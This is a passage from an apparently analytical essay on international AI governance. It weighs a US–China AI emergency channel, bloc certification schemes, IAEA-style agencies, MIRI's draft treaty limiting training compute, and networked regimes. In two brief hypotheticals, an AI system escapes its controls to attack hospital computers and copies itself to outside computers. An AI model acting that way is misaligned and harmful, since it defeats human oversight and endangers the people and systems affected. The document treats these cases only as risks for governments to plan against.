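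Even that deal would be harder for China, because Chinese companies rely more on published weights to win users, while the leading American companies usually keep theirs private. China would probably want something in return, such as supervised access to American models for its researchers or looser limits on chips. The rule would also come too late for any dangerous model already in circulation.

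Other countries would gain safer models and could ask to receive the warnings sent through the new channel. The two founders could make membership more attractive by letting members help choose the tests. But a company in a third country could still publish a model that both founders had banned. Mistral AI in France, for example, makes open models, so the deal would need French support fairly soon.

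The greater weakness is that the deal would depend on relations between two governments that have many other disputes. Their tariff truce expires in January 2027, and they still disagree about rare earths, the metals that China supplies for electronics and magnets. If one side suspended the AI talks in protest over another issue, other members would have no institution to fall back on. A small permanent staff, funded by several countries, could maintain communication and keep the definitions up to date while the two founders were in dispute.

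### Two blocs with some mutual recognition

If neither the United States nor China will join the other's regime, each could write its own standard. Companies that sell in both blocs would then want to avoid repeating tests, and countries that use both American and Chinese models would want results they could compare. For these reasons, each bloc could accept some of the other's evidence without accepting its authority.

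The outcome depends heavily on what exactly the two blocs recognise. Suppose each bloc's testers miss 20% of dangerous models, their mistakes are independent, and developers seek certification from both blocs for every dangerous model.

| Rule in a third country | Share of dangerous models let through |
|---|---|
| Only one bloc's certificate counts | 20% |
| Both certificates are necessary | 4% |
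| Either certificate is enough | 36% |

Full mutual recognition, in which a country accepts a certificate from either bloc as sufficient, would protect it less well than accepting certificates from only one. Developers would learn which bloc was easier to satisfy and go there first, and each bloc might relax its tests to attract them. Requiring both certificates is safer but gives up most of the savings.

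A better compromise would be to share evidence and let each country decide for itself. The two blocs could use the same test for whether a model helps users make biological weapons, the same format for incident reports and the same list of published models that had failed. They could still compare test results while disagreeing about censorship, privacy or the ownership of data. Each would need to rerun a random sample of the other's tests to discourage false reports.

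This arrangement requires the least from the two rivals and is the closest to what exists now. But it does little to curb a race, because each bloc could appear safe by testing the models it sold while its armed forces or leading companies hurried to build something more dangerous in private. It also works badly if countries have to choose sides. The United Arab Emirates has signed both the San Francisco Declaration and the Call for Control, and a demand to stop using Chinese technology could make such countries less willing to exchange safety information with both blocs.

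### Is a shared fear of accidents enough?

The United States and China have reason to warn each other about AI emergencies even if they do not trust each other. If a Chinese company's AI system escaped its controls and began breaking into hospital computers in several countries, American officials could mistake this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. By alerting them within the hour and sending technical details that helped American defenders recognise the system, China would avoid that retaliation and reduce the damage in the United States. Both countries also have reason to fear that terrorists could use AI to make a pathogen, which would spread across borders.

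In late September, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), though its Foreign Ministry has an interest in presenting such cooperation favourably. The summits are stronger evidence that competition has not stopped the two governments from discussing accidents. The governments agreed on the channel during an unresolved dispute over chips, and talked about guardrails only days after the United States had tightened its controls.

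Fear of AI may be an unreliable basis for coordination because the two leaders may not share it. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said the technology must develop under human control. A government that expects to win the race safely has little reason to accept joint restraint, however worried its rival may be. Bessent comes close to this position when he argues for keeping an American lead, because he treats superiority as protection.

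Fear can also discourage a government from warning a rival about an AI accident, because the rival would learn what the country's AI can do and where its safeguards failed. Suppose an escaped Chinese model would cause $4 billion of damage in China, and a prompt warning would prevent half of it because American companies would help stop the model. The warning would save China's government $2 billion, so the government would send it if it valued the secrets in it at $1 billion. If the model had escaped during a covert operation against American networks and would do no damage in China, the government would have much less reason to admit what had happened.

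Shared fear is therefore a reasonable basis for warnings about accidents that threaten both countries, and perhaps for a ban on publishing a few kinds of model. It is a much weaker basis for limits on training or military use. A state that obeyed such limits could fall behind a rival that cheated, and neither country can yet check the other's secret projects well enough to rule out cheating.

The channel could become useful even without progress on those harder questions. At the Miami summit, the two governments could list the events that require a warning, such as the theft of model weights or an AI system copying itself to outside computers. They could set a deadline for sending warnings, name the officials on duty and hold a drill in early 2027. They could also promise to keep the channel open even if the trade truce ends.

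## Would a single global authority do better?

A warning channel between the United States and China leaves each government free to ignore the warnings. A single global authority could act on them, because it would have the power to write the rules for frontier AI, inspect projects in every country and stop the dangerous ones.

*Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The idea spread quickly in 2023, when three of OpenAI's founders called for "an IAEA for superintelligence efforts" and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported them (Carnegie Endowment, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

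### Three designs for a central body

In Cosmos' *Redlining the robots*, Chesterman suggests basing his agency on a bargain. Countries such as the United States and China would share some of their technology with the rest of the world, and in return all countries would accept bans on the most dangerous activities, such as building AI that nobody can contain.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would have a similar agency set safety standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI. The agency would inspect companies and data centres itself, whereas the International AI Organization would mainly certify states. Only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips.

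The strictest design is a treaty drafted by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to control it.

| Calculations used in training | Rule in the draft treaty |
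|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a monitored site. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, because better methods would otherwise make the limits useless. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

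A technical body would run the system and could order a developer to pause a training run. In an emergency, its director could change the limits immediately for up to 30 days. An Executive Council would oversee the technical body. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and each could veto the body's decisions.

### What one body could do better

A single authority would stop governments from taking a dispute to whichever organisation suited them best. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) calls this practice "forum shopping" and describes how rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade body to the World Intellectual Property Organization, and then to the World Trade Organization (WTO), over the protests of developing countries. A government that dislikes one group's AI standards can likewise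 join another group or found its own.

Separate bodies can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments took almost 30 years to agree on an amendment to phase them down. But a body with authority over a whole subject can discourage others from acting. According to Cihon and colleagues, the WTO is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules.

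Pooling inspectors would save money and require fewer experts, who are scarce. Suppose 40 countries each need 25 specialists to test frontier models, but only for a fifth of the year. Hiring separately, they would need 1,000 people, while a shared agency could do the same work with 200.

A single global authority would help most in an emergency. Suppose a developer spreads a dangerous project across data centres in six countries, and each national regulator has a 90% chance of shutting down its part in time. The chance that all six succeed is only 53%. If the six governments had already agreed to obey one authority, a single order could start all the shutdowns at once, although each country would still have to carry it out.

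### How much authority does the IAEA have?

The IAEA can inspect a state only with that state's agreement. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks on their nuclear material. Inspectors measure the material, install seals and cameras, and compare their findings with the state's records. They monitor more than 700 declared facilities. Before 1991 they missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, so the agency introduced a stronger agreement that also lets them look for undeclared material. By June 2025, 144 states had accepted it.

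When inspectors find a serious breach, the agency's head reports it to a board of 35 governments. The board can tell the state to correct the problem and refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and France can each veto either measure. They are the only states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA does not inspect their weapons and visits only the civilian facilities they offer for inspection.

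| State | Why the board referred it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea (1993) | It refused a special inspection | It left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006; UN sanctions did not stop its programme |
| Iran (2006) | It had hidden nuclear work | UN sanctions led to a 2015 deal that later broke down; Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 |
| Syria (2011) | It had probably built a secret reactor | The Security Council took no action |

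These cases suggest that the IAEA is better at exposing violations than at ending them. It has authority over what states must show its inspectors, but it depends on the great powers to enforce its findings.

The nuclear regime has still achieved a great deal. Belfield notes that 178 of the 193 UN members belong to the IAEA, and that the agency is a success by most assessments. Many experts credit the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear-armed states. But four states outside the treaty, including North Korea, have nuclear weapons today. A regime for superintelligence might not survive even one such failure, so Scher and colleagues want stronger powers than the IAEA has.

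Their draft treaty improves on the nuclear model by applying the same limits to both leading powers, but it repeats the veto problem. A surprise inspection of a suspected secret site would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Each would have inspectors at the other's declared sites and could use satellites and spies elsewhere. The treaty would therefore be a central authority for most countries but an agreement between equals for the two leading powers.

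### What does nuclear material have that AI lacks?

Nuclear safeguards give confidence that nobody has diverted material to weapons, as Stewart (2023) explains in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*. Inspectors can measure the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need, and both are difficult to make. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so if a state declares 100 kilograms and inspectors find 92, they know that a bomb's worth is missing. No similar check could show that nobody has copied an AI model, because a thief who copies one leaves the original in place.

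Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found several other common objections. Private companies lead AI development, while governments controlled early nuclear technology. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect than uranium. Governments also lack a shared experience like the bombing of Hiroshima, which convinced them that nuclear weapons were dangerous. Afina and Lewis (2023) add in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that comparing AI to nuclear weapons distorts the debate about AI regulation.

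Belfield replies that although a finished model may be intangible, training one takes physical resources, including expensive chips and huge amounts of electricity. AI should even be easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because many steps in its supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas between six and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers monitor. Belfield also expects safety tests to help governments agree on how dangerous AI is.

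This reply works only while dangerous models need enormous training runs. Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case. The nuclear approach is therefore much better suited to governing the training of new frontier models than to controlling finished ones, which people can copy and adapt with little compute.

### Slow, brittle and open to capture

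Cihon and colleagues expect a central body to take a long time to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to take effect. Talks also tend to take longer as membership grows. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26% tariff cut, while 125 countries took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut in the trade round that began in 1986. New technologies are especially hard to negotiate over when a few states have much more at stake or when companies know much more than governments, and both are true of AI.

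A small council could decide faster. If every member must agree and each has an independent 10% chance of objecting, a proposal passes 81% of the time with two members but only 35% of the time with ten. MIRI's two-member council would gain speed by leaving almost everyone else out.

Large organisations can also fail to adapt when circumstances change. The International Labour Organization struggled to reform its own procedures in the 1990s. If a single AI agency failed, every issue it covered would suffer, and governments might be reluctant to try again. An ineffective agency that survived could be worse, because it might keep governments from creating a better one.

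Fragmentation does not clearly protect against capture. Companies could find a single agency easier to capture, since they would have only one set of officials to lobby. But in a fragmented system, rich companies and governments can afford to send people to every meeting, while small states and charities cannot.

The paper also identifies a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval, but the country left anyway. A central AI body would face similar pressure to weaken its rules to get the United States and China to join.

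Some of these dangers depend on how much the body tries to do. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), a report led jointly from Beijing and Cambridge, favours a broad system centred on the United Nations. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil doubts that one UN agency could handle subjects as different as biometric surveillance and autonomous weapons, especially when its members are so divided. An agency that covered only the training of the most dangerous models would have an easier task, and expiry dates on its rules would make it less brittle.

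### Who would restrain the authority?

An organisation strong enough to stop a superpower's AI project could do great harm if the wrong people controlled it. It would know where the world's advanced chips were and who could build powerful models. Officials could use a safety rule to hold back a rival's economy, or let a favoured country continue its AI project in secret.

Governments have rejected a central authority for this reason before. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to research reviewed by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

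MIRI's draft gives other countries similar reasons for concern. The Executive Council could amend the treaty without their consent. If there were credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence, any member could sabotage or bomb the project as a last resort, and the council would review the attack afterwards. But the council could act only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger groups of chips.

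Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but they consider the alternative more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest limiting the risk of abuse through narrow powers, transparency and control by several governments.

Their comparison is a good argument for the treaty over an unrestrained race. It is less persuasive against a weaker regime that also slowed the race but could not authorise military attacks. States could reduce the danger by separating the powers. Inspectors could report evidence to every member, a council could order halts that expired unless it renewed them, and an independent panel could hear appeals. But appeals take time, and a panel that could suspend an order might let a dangerous project finish.

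### Governing through a network

In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Klein and Patrick expect a regime complex, meaning a set of separate but related institutions, instead of a single agency. They favor this arrangement because different bodies can work on different problems at the same time, membership can vary with the subject, and governments can begin without a treaty. Climate policy already works this way, with separate bodies for scientific advice, funding and negotiations. Klein and Patrick think AI needs institutions for scientific understanding, common standards, sharing benefits and collective security.

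*Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings paper by Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), compares good AI governance to the internet, a "network of networks" with no central controller. When one internet connection fails, data can take another route. Overlapping institutions could provide similar backup, and governments could learn by comparing their results. The paper also notes that the internet has helped harmful information spread, and that engineers have had to add security that its designers left out.

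Overlap between institutions can be useful because one may catch a dangerous model that another has missed, but only if more than one is looking. The internet can route around a broken connection because other routers have the job of passing data on. Similarly, adding more institutions does not help if none of them has the job of stopping a dangerous training run.

Today's AI agreements have this gap. Suppose a company in a country that has joined none of them begins training a model that could design biological weapons. The UN's scientific panel could describe the danger, safety institutes could explain how to test for it, and the signatories of the Paris Declaration could share a warning. Only the company's own government could order it to stop, and that government might want the model. Klein and Patrick recognise that a regime complex can leave such gaps and make it harder to hold governments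 accountable. They recommend agreeing on shared principles from the start, but principles do not give anyone the power to act.

A central agency would fill the gap only if states gave it that power. Governments sometimes leave a task undone because each assumes another body is handling it, and better coordination can solve that problem. In other cases, they leave it undone because they do not want anyone to have the power to do it. Cihon and colleagues warn that centralisation may then solve the wrong problem, since a new organisation would not remove the geopolitical obstacle. Roberts and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend strengthening and connecting existing institutions.

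### Can a loose system grow into a stronger one?

States do not have to choose a permanent design now. The WTO grew out of a looser trade agreement and many smaller deals, a process that lasted from 1947 to 1995. The IAEA began in 1957 with safeguards for research reactors and small power plants. The NPT greatly expanded the agency's role after taking effect in 1970, and stronger inspections came only in 1997. Both institutions became more powerful without starting as a strong global authority, but states may not have 40 years to repeat this process for AI.

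Belfield proposes five steps for national AI safety institutes: test models, work together, agree on common safeguards, monitor compliance and finally try out inspections of data centres. By late 2026 governments had taken the first two steps and begun discussing the third. MIRI's staged plan starts with a joint American and Chinese declaration on responsible AI and some sharing of information. In the second stage, the two governments would set up secure communication channels, confidentially describe their most important AI systems each year and notify each other before large training runs. The new US–China channel resembles the communication channels in that second stage, but neither government has promised to describe its systems or give notice of training runs.

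Existing bodies can also make it harder to create a stronger one, because their members may defend them or use them to avoid stricter rules. Cihon and colleagues suggest checking regularly whether AI institutions contradict one another, cooperate and fill gaps. If gaps remained, governments would have evidence that they needed a stronger body.

A crisis could speed up the process. Hatz describes research on the years after the first atomic bombs, when governments seriously considered plans that would normally have seemed extreme, though most of those plans failed. An AI disaster might create a similar opportunity, so it makes sense to draft and debate a treaty in advance. But leaders might also rush to create an agency with too much power, and it could be hard to reform after the emergency.

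### Which jobs need a central body?

Most AI governance can stay decentralised. A few tasks need a shared record or decision, but not all of them require an organisation with power over states.

| Task | Does it need a central body? |
|---|---|
| Rules on privacy, jobs and bias | No. Countries can reasonably choose different rules |
| Testing models | Mostly no. Several institutes can test the same model, as long as their methods are comparable |
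| Emergency warnings | A small one, to keep a list of contacts and pass messages on at any hour |
| Tracking advanced chips | A shared register, so that a chip cannot disappear between two national lists |
| Inspecting rival states | A joint team or neutral agency that the rivals both accept |
| Halting a dangerous training run | Probably, if the states involved cannot rely on one another to act |

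The first five tasks could begin with a modest secretariat. The strongest reason to create a more powerful central body is the power to halt training. That body would need technical staff who could recognise the danger, a clear procedure for reaching a decision within hours, and governments that had promised in advance to carry out the decision. It would not need its own police or army. An order to halt a project in the United States or China would work only if that country's government chose to obey it.
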